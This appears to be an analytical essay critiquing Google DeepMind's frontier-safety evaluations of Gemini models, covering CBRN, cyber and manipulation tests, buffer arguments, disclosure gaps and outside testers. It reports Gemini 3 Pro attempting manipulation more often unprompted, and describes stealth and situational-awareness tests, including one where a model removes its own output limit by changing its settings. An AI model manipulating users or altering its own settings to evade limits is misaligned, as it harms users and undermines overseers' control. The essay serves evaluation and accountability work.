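Google's May 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro describes two methods for testing CBRN risks. One uses multiple-choice tests written outside Google. These include a virology test from SecureBio, three parts of LAB-Bench (which covers biology laboratory work), and the biology and chemistry questions from a benchmark that uses related knowledge as a stand-in for knowledge about weapons of mass destruction.

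Google ran each test 100 times with the answer options shuffled and reported the average score. This removes the effect of any preference a model has for a certain answer position. If B were the right answer to 40% of the questions, a model that knew nothing and always picked B would score 40% in a single run. With four options in random order, its average would fall to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. But the repetition adds no new questions, so it can't correct for a test that covers the wrong topics.

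A low score on these tests can help rule out danger, but a high score can't establish that a model is dangerous. Google calls the knowledge tested "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing severe harm. A model that lacks the knowledge an attacker needs can't supply it. A model that has the knowledge may still fail to explain the steps in a usable order or work out why an experiment went wrong, and the attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill.

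The tests become less useful as models improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored significantly higher than the best earlier Gemini model on every benchmark. Six months later, in the Gemini 3 Pro framework report, Google described a low score as only "an indirect signal" that a model is less likely to help an attacker.

### Open-ended questions and the verdict on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In the other method, specialists judge the model's written answers to open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Some are questions a layperson might ask, and others would challenge someone with a PhD and many years of experience. They cover separate steps of a longer process and involve attackers with different equipment and aims. The specialists consider whether an answer is accurate and complete, and whether someone could act on it. Google had put the same questions to older models, so the specialists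 could compare model generations. Google had no open-ended tests of its own for chemical weapons at the time and left those to outside testers.

Under version 2.0 of the framework, a model reached the CBRN CCL if it could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave accurate, detailed answers that could make several stages of an attack easier. But the model did not "consistently or completely" get an attacker past the key bottlenecks, the hard steps an attack depends on. Google concluded that the model had reached neither the CCL nor the alert threshold. It described a steady rise in ability from Gemini 1.5 Pro through 2.0 to 2.5 Pro, and reached the same conclusion about bottlenecks for all its models at the time.

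Google also pointed out that users could already get many of the same answers from Gemini 2.0. This is weak support for the verdict, because a footnote defines the CCL relative to using no generative AI, so help that Gemini 2.0 already offered still counts towards the level.

The argument about bottlenecks is better, but partial help can matter too. In a hypothetical attack with three difficult steps, an attacker with a 10% chance of completing each step would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing all three. If a model raised the chance to 50% on two of the steps and didn't help with the third, the overall chance would be 1 in 40. The attacker would still probably fail, but would be 25 times as likely to succeed. Whether a model provides "substantial" help therefore depends on how much it improves the attacker's chances at each step, as well as on whether it solves them all.

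### The alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google ran its full set of tests on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think because the model differed so much from earlier versions of 2.5 Pro. In the August 2025 card, Google reports that Deep Think had reached the CBRN alert threshold. Google says in the results table that it needs "more evaluation" to decide whether the model had also reached the CCL, and says later in the card that it cannot rule this out.

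The main evidence came from 15 experts, eight from Google and seven from outside, who worked through specific attack scenarios with the model. Google then asked them how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model's help, and how much time the attacker would save. They judged that, compared with web searches, the model gave substantial help with some parts of an attack.

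The experts disagreed about how likely an attack would be to succeed without the model, which makes their answers hard to combine. If one expert puts that chance at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100, and both think the model doubles it, the second expert's estimate of the added risk is ten times the first's. Google doesn't give the estimates or their range, so readers can't tell whether most of the experts were alarmed or only a few.

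Google released the model with extra safeguards: limits on how much each person could use it, measures to block dangerous answers, and an automated system that flagged suspicious use for human reviewers, including CBRN specialists. Google could then disable the accounts of people who had seriously misused the model. It argued that developing a weapon would take many exchanges with the model, which would give Google many chances to detect it. If each harmful exchange had a 5% chance of being flagged, 50 exchanges would have a 92% chance of producing at least one flag. But that calculation treats the exchanges as independent, and an attacker who learns to phrase one request innocently can probably do so again. The monitoring may also catch the attacker only after the model has answered.

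Other companies have also added safeguards without being sure they were necessary. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote Anthropic's explanation that it added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out the risk. This approach is sensible when tests are uncertain, but the decision to add safeguards may then reflect weak tests rather than a very capable model.

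### Deep Think's other results

Deep Think stayed below the CCLs in the other risk areas. Google reports that Deep Think solved 73 of 76 easy, all 13 medium and 3 of 13 hard challenges in the older set of hacking challenges. In the key skills benchmark, it solved 6 of 8 easy, 17 of 28 medium and 4 of 12 hard challenges. Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges according to the technical report, but Google had since made a few of the benchmark's challenges more realistic and therefore harder. Deep Think remained above the alert threshold for cyberattacks.

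On RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks, Deep Think averaged 0.96, just below the human-written solutions' score of 1. Google had reported 0.73 for the March version of 2.5 Pro, yet it describes the two models' performance as "broadly similar" because Deep Think did better on some tasks and worse on others.

Deep Think solved 3 of 11 challenges in situational awareness and 1 of 4 in stealth. Google says it left out a fifth stealth challenge, which earlier models had solved, and assumed Deep Think would solve it too. Counting that challenge, Deep Think's stealth score would be 2 of 5, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The omission probably also explains why the Gemini 3 Pro report mentions both four and five stealth challenges. If so, Gemini 3 Pro's 1 of 4 may not be a decline from 2.5 Pro's 2 of 5.

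Google tested a preliminary form of Deep Think, with a slightly different prompt and different technical settings from the released version. It did not believe these differences affected its conclusions.

### Expected harm and Gemini 3 Pro

In November 2025, Google reported that further analysis had "confirmed" that Deep Think had not reached the CBRN CCL. This mattered because Google had released the model under a precautionary verdict three months earlier. But Google reports the finding in half a sentence, without describing the analysis or saying whether it ran new tests or reinterpreted the old results.

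By then, version 3.0 of the framework had changed the CCL. A model now reaches it if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help in a set of reference scenarios to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The new definition covers better-equipped attackers than the old one. Google must also judge how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do.

Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by its damage. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the additional expected harm would be 10 deaths a year. If the real increase were a tenth as large, it would be one death a year. Small errors in estimating the probability of a rare event can therefore change the result greatly. Google drew its scenarios and estimates from published literature, case studies, surveys of experts and its own staff,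 and calls the estimates "highly uncertain" because historical data is so scarce. It used the estimates to prioritize the scenarios and to indicate how much harm could follow if a model helped an attacker.

Google also improved the tests. Experts tried to get useful information from Gemini 3 Pro for each stage of a scenario, and compared what they got with a prepared summary of what an attacker could find online. This comparison is better than the one used for Gemini 2.0 because it measures what the model adds to a web search. The tests now also covered chemical weapons.

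In the biological, chemical and radiological scenarios, the model mainly saved time by bringing together public information, but its answers lacked enough detail or correct sequences of steps. On nuclear topics, its answers were generally accurate and usable but added little to what is on the web. The open-ended questions gave similar results. In the multiple-choice tests, the model did significantly better than its predecessors on LAB-Bench, particularly on DNA cloning. It did not do significantly better on SecureBio's virology test, which covers troubleshooting complex laboratory procedures. Google concluded that the model had reached neither the CCL nor the alert threshold, and kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

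The virology result fits Google's conclusion, since an inexperienced attacker would need the most help when an experiment fails. Time savings are harder to dismiss because, although they may do little for a novice who would fail anyway, they could matter to a moderately equipped group that might succeed with enough time. The new CCL includes such groups.

Google acknowledges that judging written answers may miss practical laboratory skills, which are hard to put into words. It therefore considered early results from a trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated and helped to fund. Panoplia randomly assigned novices to do laboratory work related to a biological threat, either with language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with internet access alone. Such a trial tests whether models help novices do laboratory work more directly than any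 written test. But Google calls the results only a "useful signal" and doesn't say how many people took part or how the two groups performed. It says only in general terms that its evidence, including the trial, did not show dangerous uplift from Gemini 3 Pro.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes a study in which researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley found that models including Gemini 2.5 Pro helped novices do better on written knowledge tasks related to bioweapons. The benefit varied between disciplines. Better written answers don't necessarily mean more success in the laboratory, so the missing figures from the Panoplia trial are especially regrettable.

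### From "not reached" to "cannot rule out"

In July 2026, five months after releasing Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google still said its models had not reached the level. According to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, based this on the evaluations Google runs throughout development.

Three months later, Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached the CBRN CCL. It could not rule this out for the cyberattack CCL either. Google had already come to the same conclusion about CBRN for Deep Think at that model's launch.

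The Argon safety report devotes about five pages to the CBRN CCL assessment. In the chapter on misuse safeguards, the coverage tests include all four kinds of weapon, but the part on resistance to jailbreaks refers only to "chemical & biological harm".

### What secrecy protects

The three documents with the fullest CBRN results in 2025 gave readers different amounts of evidence.

| Model | CBRN verdict | What Google published | What it left out |
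|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | Alert threshold and CCL not reached | Chart of multiple-choice scores, summary of the specialists' findings | Number of open-ended questions and graders, individual grades |
| 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Alert threshold reached, CCL not ruled out at first | Chart, summary of findings, number of red-team experts, outline of safeguards | Threat models, experts' estimates, safety case |
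| 3 Pro, November 2025 | Alert threshold and CCL not reached | Chart, findings by type of weapon, outline of threat modelling | Scenarios, estimates of harm, figures from the laboratory trial |

Google has good reasons to withhold some of this. Attackers could learn from a detailed threat model which steps are hardest and where an AI model could help, and they could use the test questions and the model's best answers as instructions. In the Deep Think card, Google says it is keeping the details of its threat models private to prevent misuse.

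But that reason doesn't cover everything in the last column. The number of graders, how often they agreed, and the median and range of the 15 experts' estimates would not help anyone build a weapon. Google already publishes similar figures for hacking, such as the number of challenges a model solved, which show how capable it is without revealing how to break into a server. The company could also publish an estimate of how much a model helps overall without saying which steps it helps with.

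A high estimate might advertise the model to attackers, and an average of 15 guesses might look more precise than it is. These are reasonable objections to publishing a figure, but Google had already told the public that Deep Think offered substantial help with some parts of an attack, so a figure would have added little to the advertisement. Publishing the whole range of estimates would have made the uncertainty plain.

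Secrecy is also a bigger problem when the finding suits Google. The alert for Deep Think, like the earlier one for cyberattacks, was fairly credible because it was inconvenient for the company. The later decision that the model had not reached the CCL was convenient, and outsiders had no evidence to check it against. Regulators may see more under the EU's Code of Practice, and it makes sense to share the threat models with officials who have a duty of confidentiality. But Google DeepMind tells the public that the safety reports contain "the full results from our evaluations", which overstates what the Gemini 3 Pro report discloses about CBRN.

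### Early experiments on persuasion

Studies of manipulation don't require the same secrecy, since researchers can describe how they tried to persuade people without revealing anything very dangerous. For their 2024 companion paper to the Gemini 1.0 report, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind paid participants to chat with the first generation of Gemini models. In separate experiments, a model tried to get participants to like it, give money to charity, or change their minds about a factual question. In another, it had a hidden aim, such as getting the participant to click a link or run code. The models sometimes succeeded, but the results were mixed overall.

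Version 2.0 of the framework did not cover persuasion, so Google reported no manipulation results among the framework tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025 or Deep Think in August. Readers therefore had no comparable result to show whether the newer models were more persuasive than Gemini 1.0.

Google returned to manipulation in September 2025, when *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced version 3.0 of the framework, which covers a wider set of risks. A model reaches the new manipulation CCL if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and this would reasonably result in additional expected harm at severe scale. Google distinguishes between harm from the process, when a model gets around a person's ability to reason, and harm from the outcome, such as financial loss or damage to democracy. The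 framework concerns outcomes. Google calls the CCL exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is still at an early stage.

### The study of 610 people

For Gemini 3 Pro, Google measured both how often the model tried to manipulate people and whether it succeeded. To measure the attempts, Google had the model talk to another chatbot that played a user facing a decision. Google told Gemini only to help the user decide in one version of the test, and in the other told it to argue for a particular choice and described manipulative techniques it could use. An automated system then looked for signs of manipulation in these conversations and in the logs of the study with people.

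Gemini 3 Pro showed these signs more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro in both versions, though Google doesn't give the rates. The increase in the first version is more worrying because nobody had asked the model to persuade anyone. Google says it will monitor this and look into further safeguards. The result has little influence on the verdict because the CCL concerns people who misuse a model to manipulate others, but ordinary users who ask for neutral advice could still be affected.

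To measure success, Google recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Some talked to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them, while 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the same position. Everyone rated their opinion before and after. Google also tested behaviour by asking whether they would sign a petition or donate to a relevant cause. An ethics committee within Google DeepMind, staffed and chaired by outside academics, approved the study.

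Google compared the groups with an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the share of people who show it divided by the share who don't. In a hypothetical case where 30% of the chatbot group and 20% of the flashcard group changed their minds, the odds would be 0.43 and 0.25, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.7. A reader could easily take this to mean that the share who changed their minds was 70% higher in the chatbot group, when it was 50% higher.

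Both Gemini models did significantly better than the flashcards on most measures. Google found no significant difference between the two models and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not near the alert threshold, but it did not say what the threshold was.

The comparison with flashcards supports the finding that a chatbot can be more persuasive than written arguments. It doesn't isolate the effect of manipulation, because the chatbot could also persuade people by making good arguments and answering their objections. A third group, talking to a chatbot limited to honest arguments, would have helped to separate these effects. It might also have shown why Gemini 3 Pro's more frequent use of manipulative techniques did not make it measurably more persuasive.

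The lack of a difference between the models is weaker evidence. Google reports 421 people in the persuasion condition, and it isn't clear whether they were split between the two models. Even if 421 people had talked to each model, a study of that size would usually miss a real difference of five percentage points, such as 30% against 35%. It could detect a large jump in persuasiveness, which matters most for a CCL, but it could miss several small increases in a row.

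A single conversation about a petition is also far from the severe harm in the definition. Researchers can't ethically test whether a model could ruin people financially or draw them into extremism, so they must infer the danger from milder effects. People may easily give up a small sum or sign a petition and still resist pressure on a decision that matters to them. But someone who talks to a chatbot every day for months may be easier to influence than a participant in one short study.

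Version 3.1 of the framework still includes manipulation among the misuse risks with CCLs. Google describes these risks as misuse that could "reasonably result in large scale harm". The CCL assessment for manipulation in the Argon report is about 11 pages long, more than twice as long as the one for CBRN.

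## Safety conclusions carried over from earlier models

For several Gemini models, Google has inferred from an earlier model's results that the new one is unlikely to have reached a critical capability level (CCL), rather than running its full set of dangerous-capability tests. This saves a lot of work, since the full tests include expert red teaming and studies with hundreds of volunteers. But the inference is reliable only if the comparison between the two models is sound, and Google publishes little about that comparison.

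### The safety buffer

Google's general argument relies on the gap between each alert threshold and the CCL above it, which it calls a "safety buffer". Google set out the argument in the May 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google repeated it in the card for 3.1 Pro. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. The alert threshold is well below the CCL.
2. Ability grows fairly smoothly, so no model will gain enough before the next regular tests to cross the whole gap.
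3. The earlier model stayed below the alert threshold.
4. Therefore, models developed before the next regular tests will stay below the CCL.

Smooth growth is not enough, because a smooth rise can still be steep. Suppose ability had a single scale, with the alert threshold at *A*, the CCL at *C* and the largest possible gain between tests at *G*. A model below *A* at one test would still be below *A* + *G* at the next, so it would stay below the CCL if *G* were no larger than *C* − *A*. With the CCL at 100 points, *G* could be as large as 30 if the threshold were 70, but only 5 if it were 95.

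Google gives no figure in either card for the gap or for the gain it expects, so readers can't check whether the buffer is wide enough. Google has more recently described the thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the CCLs. If that reflects practice, the buffer has narrowed and the argument is weaker.

### The case for steady progress

For the second premise, Google refers readers to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper by its own researchers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches highly skilled people at a wide range of mental work. The paper assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that AI's general ability rises fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort, without large jumps.

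They can accept some surprises, as long as these are rare, narrow and not too large. A model must not go from complete inability to reliable success at a task in one step, because the severe harms they consider require complex plans that an unreliable model would fail to carry out. They argue that a leap in one narrow ability is less of a problem because the model's other weaknesses would probably hold it back.

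The team supports the assumption with evidence from other technologies and from AI itself. Large jumps are rare in fields where many people are working hard on a problem, because progress comes from many separate improvements. Performance on broad AI benchmarks is also fairly predictable. In one study the team cites, forecasts of overall scores were within 20 percentage points of the actual scores when training compute rose tenfold.

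Sudden gains on single tasks happen, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct. The two they describe, involving GPT-3 and GPT-4, each came with a roughly tenfold or greater increase in training compute. Some other apparent jumps came from how the tests were scored. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer can show no progress even while a model's answers are steadily improving.

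This is good evidence about general ability, but CCLs concern particular abilities. The team acknowledges that scores on individual tasks are often unpredictable even when the average is predictable. The argument about other weaknesses also fails for a model that already helps with every step of an attack except one, because a narrow improvement at that step would let it help with the whole attack.

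Gemini 3.1 Pro improved rapidly on three situational-awareness challenges but did not pass the alert threshold. This fits the team's view that unexpected results in a narrow area are tolerable.

### Faster research, new tools and specialised versions

The continuity assumption sets no limit on how much AI can progress in a month. Shah and colleagues think that AI could greatly speed up AI research. The inputs would then grow faster, and ability could seem to jump between two dates. Google, however, tests "at a fixed cadence", according to the 3.1 Pro card. An interval that was short enough in 2025 may be too long once AI does more of the research, and Google would then need to shorten it or widen the buffer. More frequent testing is the right kind of response, and Google did promise it after the cyberattack alert for 2.5 Pro.

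The third premise can also become false without a new model, because better tools can raise an existing model's scores after it has been tested. This probably happened with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Shah and colleagues describe a worse case, in which people outside the company find a technique that greatly improves a model already in public use. Many users would then have access to capabilities that nobody had tested for safety.

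Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further for a particular purpose, raises a similar difficulty, because a little extra computation may add a lot of ability. When Google said in April 2025 that it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family, Kevin Bankston worried that these reports might leave out versions tailored to coding or cybersecurity. He warned that such versions can behave very differently from the model they come from, Kahn and Nolan reported.

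In July 2026, Help Net Security reported on Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version of Flash for finding software vulnerabilities. In November, Google DeepMind's list of model cards still had no entry for it, and the card for the ordinary 3.5 Flash does not cover the specialised version's performance. A general model's cyber assessment is a poor basis for judging a model trained for security work.

Fine-tuning can also change how a model tends to behave without making it more capable, and the buffer argument doesn't cover this. Two models could score the same on stealth while one is much more inclined to deceive its users.

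### Testing again after a jump

Google guards against these problems by retesting some later versions of a model. In the Gemini 3 Pro framework report, Google says it assesses each new frontier model for its first release outside the company, and assesses later versions again if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

Google decides whether a later version meets that condition by running general tests of skills such as coding, reasoning and work in several languages, for example after a training run. This filter is sensible because a model that improves greatly at dangerous tasks will usually improve at related harmless ones too. But a narrow gain, such as better troubleshooting in virology, might hardly affect the general scores. Google also gives no figure for what counts as "material", so outsiders can't tell whether it applies the rule consistently.

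Gemini 2.5 Deep Think shows how much the safeguard can matter. In May 2025, Google wrote that, based on its tests of 2.5 Pro, it was confident that models developed before the next regular tests were unlikely to reach any CCL except the one for help with cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for that CCL. Google released Deep Think, from the same family, three months later. According to Google, Deep Think scored 60.7% on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 31.6% for 2.5 Pro.

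Google ran the full tests, which led to the CBRN alert. It later found that Deep Think was below the CCL, which matched the prediction from May. But if Google had relied on that prediction, it would have had no new evidence of the risk at launch and less reason to add the extra safeguards.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its May update

Google based its early confidence in Gemini 2.5 Pro on its tests of Gemini 2.0. The buffer is designed to allow for outcomes like the cyberattack alert that followed, since a model may use up part of the buffer before the next tests detect it.

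Outsiders couldn't examine the inference while it was still needed. Gemini 2.0 Pro has no model card, so its results first appeared alongside those of 2.5 Pro.

For the updated 2.5 Pro of May 2025, Google relied on its tests of the March version and repeated only some of the cyber tests. This was reasonable because the two versions were six weeks apart and scored similarly on most general benchmarks, and the clearest improvement was in coding, which is closely related to hacking.

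The results table in the card is less precise than the text. In the text, Google concludes from its March tests that the May version was "unlikely" to reach the other CCLs. The table lists the May version's results as not available in three of the four risk areas, but a single column of verdicts, "CCL not reached", covers both versions. A reader who looks only at the table could mistake Google's prediction about the May version for a test result.

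### A weaker model in the same family

In December 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that it could rely on Gemini 3 Pro's results for Gemini 3 Flash because 3 Flash was less capable and 3 Pro had not reached any Critical Capability Level (CCL).

This argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on a buffer or on smooth growth. If a model can't do something, a model that is weaker in every relevant way can't do it either. The argument works even for cyberattacks, where 3 Pro had already crossed the alert threshold.

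However, the safety conclusion carries over only if 3 Flash is weaker in each risk area, which a lower general score doesn't guarantee. Google doesn't compare the models by area in the card. Price also matters for cyberattacks, because Google assesses how much a model reduces an attacker's costs. A slightly weaker but much cheaper model could be more useful to an attacker who needs thousands of attempts.

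### Flash models that outperformed the tested model

Google DeepMind changed its argument again in 2026, when its Flash models began to outperform the Pro model whose test results it used to assess them. It based its safety conclusion about 3.5 Flash on tests of 3.1 Pro, which it described as its most generally capable model. It wrote that 3.5 Flash "excels at agents and coding" but had no material increase in performance relevant to the company's frontier safety work.

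On the card's general benchmarks, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher than 3.1 Pro on terminal coding (76.2% against 70.3%) but lower on abstract puzzles (72.1% against 77.1%) and on a broad academic exam. Google ran additional cyber tests, which were necessary for the buffer argument because 3.1 Pro was already above the cyber alert threshold. Google reported that 3.5 Flash remained below the CCL but gave no scores.

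For 3.6 Flash, Google DeepMind again relied on its safety conclusions for 3.1 Pro and added cyber tests without giving figures. Comparing the new model with 3.1 Pro was better than comparing it with 3.5 Flash, since a series of small gains could otherwise add up unnoticed. But the claim of no material increase was now harder to accept. On MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, 3.6 Flash scored 63.9%, compared with 42.6% for 3.1 Pro. On a test of long software-engineering tasks, 3.6 Flash scored 49%, compared with 12% for 3.1 Pro.

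Machine-learning engineering is a large part of AI research, which is one of the framework's risk areas. Google may have had good reason to discount the increase, since its CCL for automation requires a model to replace a whole research team, and even a big improvement on engineering tasks could leave a model far short of that. If so, Google should have said that its verdict rested on the distance to the CCL, instead of writing that there was no material increase. Google mentions no new test of AI research ability for 3.6 Flash.

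### The full test of Gemini 3.7 Flash

Three weeks later, Google published a full assessment of Gemini 3.7 Flash under version 3.1 of the framework. Google DeepMind reported that the model had reached no CCL or tracked capability level (TCL). It could complete individual coding tasks but could not link them into a research project without human help, and it stayed below the alert threshold for AI research. Since 3.7 Flash is built on 3.6 Flash and is more capable, this result also supports the earlier conclusion that 3.6 Flash was below the CCLs.

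The assessment also found that Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached the alert threshold for CBRN, which 3.1 Pro had not. Google could have missed this if it had carried over the conclusion from an earlier model. Some experts who tested 3.7 Flash obtained accurate and usable information for every stage of both attack scenarios. Google still judged the model below the CCL because its average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it explicitly to get some of the details.

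Gemini 3.6 Flash may have crossed the same threshold in July. It scored 76.1% on a benchmark of real-world biology research tasks, not far below the 82.1% of 3.7 Flash, but Google reported no CBRN tests of it. The buffer argument is meant to show that a model is below the CCL, but it can't show that the model is below the alert threshold, so the warning may come one or more models late. The delay probably did little harm in this case, because Google had already strengthened the CBRN and cyber safeguards on 3.6 Flash.

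For Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in September, Google DeepMind relied on the results of 3.7 Flash and again reported no material increase in the framework's risk areas. Gemini 3.7 Flash was above the alert thresholds for CBRN and cyberattacks, so the buffer argument does not apply to those areas, yet Google mentions no additional tests for either. The verdict depends entirely on how similar the two models are, and Google gives no figures for that similarity in the framework section of the card. This is the weakest of the carried-over verdicts, and additional tests like those for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash would have strengthened it.

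### Following the references

The table shows how Google reached each verdict and where to look for detailed evidence. The count in the last column includes the model's own card.

| Model | Basis for the CCL verdict | Framework tests of the model itself | Documents to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro (March version) | Tests of 2.0 at first, then its own | Full | 1 |
| 2.5 Pro (May version) | March version | Some cyber tests | 1 |
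| 2.5 Deep Think | Its own tests | Full | 1 |
| 3 Flash | 3 Pro, a more capable model | None mentioned | 2 |
| 3.1 Pro | Its own tests | Full, published in summary | 2, the second about 3 Pro |
| 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash | 3.1 Pro | Cyber tests, no figures | 3, the third about 3 Pro |
| 3.7 Flash | Its own tests | Full, summarised in the card | 2 |
| 3.8 Flash | 3.7 Flash | None mentioned | 3 |

The 3.6 Flash model card refers readers to the 3.1 Pro card, which refers them to the Gemini 3 Pro framework report. That report came out three months before 3.1 Pro and eight months before 3.6 Flash, so it contains results for neither and is mainly useful for explaining the methods. The latest detailed results in this chain are for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google has since replaced with a stronger model.

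Readers must follow a longer chain of model cards to find other safety information. To find out which content policies apply to 3.7 Flash, or how Google approached its safety evaluation, they must go from its card to those for 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3 Flash and 3 Pro. That makes five documents, or six for someone who starts at 3.8 Flash. The smaller models have a separate chain, in which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the model's basis.

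References like these avoid repeating policies that haven't changed, but they work less well for information that does change. The description of 3.7 Flash's training data is also at the end of the five-card path, in Google's November 2025 card for 3 Pro. But 3.7 Flash has some knowledge of events up to March 2026, and the 3 Pro card can't describe data created after it was published.

Google also reports some test results only by comparing a model with an earlier one. In the 3.7 Flash card, it writes that the model performs similarly to 3.1 Pro on stealth, and in the 3.1 Pro card, that 3.1 Pro performs similarly to 3 Pro. Only the 3 Pro report includes a count. These comparisons can hide a gradual change, since each model could be slightly stealthier than the last without any one difference seeming important.

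### One full report per model family

Google had promised one technical report per model family, and it kept that promise for Gemini 2.5 with a report that also covered Gemini 2.0. Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 each had their own report.

Gemini 3 appears to have had no technical report. In the cards for 3 Flash, 3.1 Pro and the Flash models from 3.5 to 3.8, Google refers readers to other cards and to framework reports, but never to one on Gemini 3 itself. The Gemini 3 Pro card links to the 2.5 technical report for references on architecture. The August 2025 Deep Think card already lacked the promise of one technical report per family.

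Google expanded the Gemini 3 Pro card, which it says has "more essential information" about the model family than earlier cards. The framework report also covers dangerous capabilities at greater length than the 2.5 technical report. Coverage shrank mainly on other safety topics, from about nine pages in the 2.5 technical report to three in the 3 Pro card.

Google has published more than one report on dangerous capabilities for the Gemini 3 family, but its coverage of the models is uneven. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash each have a framework report. Gemini 3.1 Pro was fully evaluated but has only a summary, and 3.5, 3.6 and 3.8 Flash rely on conclusions about other models. The 3.7 Flash report came out after the model's card. Google DeepMind wrote in an early version of the card that the report would be published "shortly", and later replaced that sentence with a link.

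A report for every model would be excessive. Google released four main Flash models between May and September 2026, much of the text would be the same, and studies with experts and volunteers take time. But model families are a poor basis for deciding when to report, because Google chooses where each family begins and ends, and models within one can differ widely. In the Gemini 3 family, scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 33.6% for 3 Flash to 72.1% for 3.5 Flash. Google could rerun its automated tests on each model, publish those scores, and reserve the slower human studies for larger changes.

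### Detail in companion papers

Google has also published much of the explanation of its tests in separate research papers. Shah and colleagues make the argument for continuity, Rodriguez and colleagues give the reasoning behind the cyber challenges, and Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues describe the stealth and situational-awareness challenges. Google took its distinction between process and outcome harms in manipulation from a 2024 paper by El-Sayed and colleagues.

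Readers sometimes need these papers to understand a sentence in a later model card. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card names the three situational-awareness challenges that the model had almost mastered, including "max tokens", but doesn't explain them. The Gemini 3 Pro report explains that in "max tokens", the model has to produce a long answer while a setting severely limits the length of its output. It can succeed only by noticing this limit and changing its own settings to remove it.

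Examining both the evidence and the methods behind the conclusion about 3.6 Flash requires eight documents: the two cards, the Gemini 3 Pro report, these four papers and METR's paper on RE-Bench. Specialists can manage this, and they benefit because a full paper explains a test better than a few lines in a card and gives other researchers something specific to criticise or reuse.

But the papers stay the same while the tests and models change. Google, for example, dropped a stealth challenge and added harder cyber challenges. A paper from 2025 also has no results for a model from 2026. Google can therefore leave the explanation of a method to companion papers, but it still needs to publish scores for each new model and note any changes to the test.

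## What outside testers and reviewers add

Google designs most of the tests of its own models and writes up the results, so readers have good reason to want outside checks. Some outsiders test the models, often at Google's invitation, and others examine what Google has published.

### Which testers Google names

The Future of Life Institute counted half a page on outside tests in the 2.5 Pro Preview card. The June 2025 technical report has about three pages on them. Google did not name any of the testers until August, when it listed four for TIME: the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

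In the Gemini 3 Pro framework report of November 2025, Google attributes the outside findings to "third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't tell how many groups took part. Google says it chose the groups for their expertise and let them use their own methods. It also says their findings informed its decision on the critical capability levels (CCLs). The UK institute, by contrast, got access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release. Google doesn't say how long the Gemini 3 Pro testers had, whether they could read the model's reasoning, or which safeguards were active.

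The testers worked with an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google describes as similar to the final one. Google's general tests showed no material change in ability between the two, so it is reasonable to apply the testers' results about what the model can do to the final version. There is less support for applying their results about tendencies such as deception, which can change without any gain in ability.

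Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who reviews AI companies' safety documents at length, could not see why Google left out the testers' names. Mowshowitz argued that named testers could confirm the basic facts in Google's account and that they were not alarmed, even if their full reports took longer. This is a modest request. Google names Panoplia Laboratories, which ran the laboratory trial with novices, in the same report, though a specialist in nuclear weapons might prefer to avoid publicity.

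Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a February review of its work on responsible AI, also names testers of Gemini 3. It lists the same four organisations that Google had named to TIME, followed by "and more". The UK institute had early access, and the other three provided independent assessments, but Google doesn't link any of them to a particular finding. Apollo may well have run the deception and sabotage tests, since they closely resemble those it runs for other companies, but neither document confirms this.

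In the same review, Google goes too far when it writes that outside scrutiny "validates that our models adhere to the safety practices" in its framework. According to the framework report, the groups tested what the model can do and how it tends to behave, and those tests can't establish whether Google followed its own procedures.

Google's agreement with the UK institute looks more promising. It covers access to Google's proprietary models, collaborative research, and joint reports and publications, so at least one tester has a formal route to publishing results.

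### What they found in Gemini 3 Pro

The table summarises the outside findings as Google reports them.

| Risk area | What the outsiders tested | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Attack scenarios | Saves time for technically trained users, but has little and sometimes negative value for others |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | A series of evaluations | "Moderate" potential for misuse, the second-lowest of four grades |
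| Cyberattacks | Realistic hacking tasks | Faster than people at some well-defined tasks, weaker on hard ones |
| Manipulation | About 75,000 prompts on topics such as extremism and harm to democracy | Low rate of overtly harmful answers |
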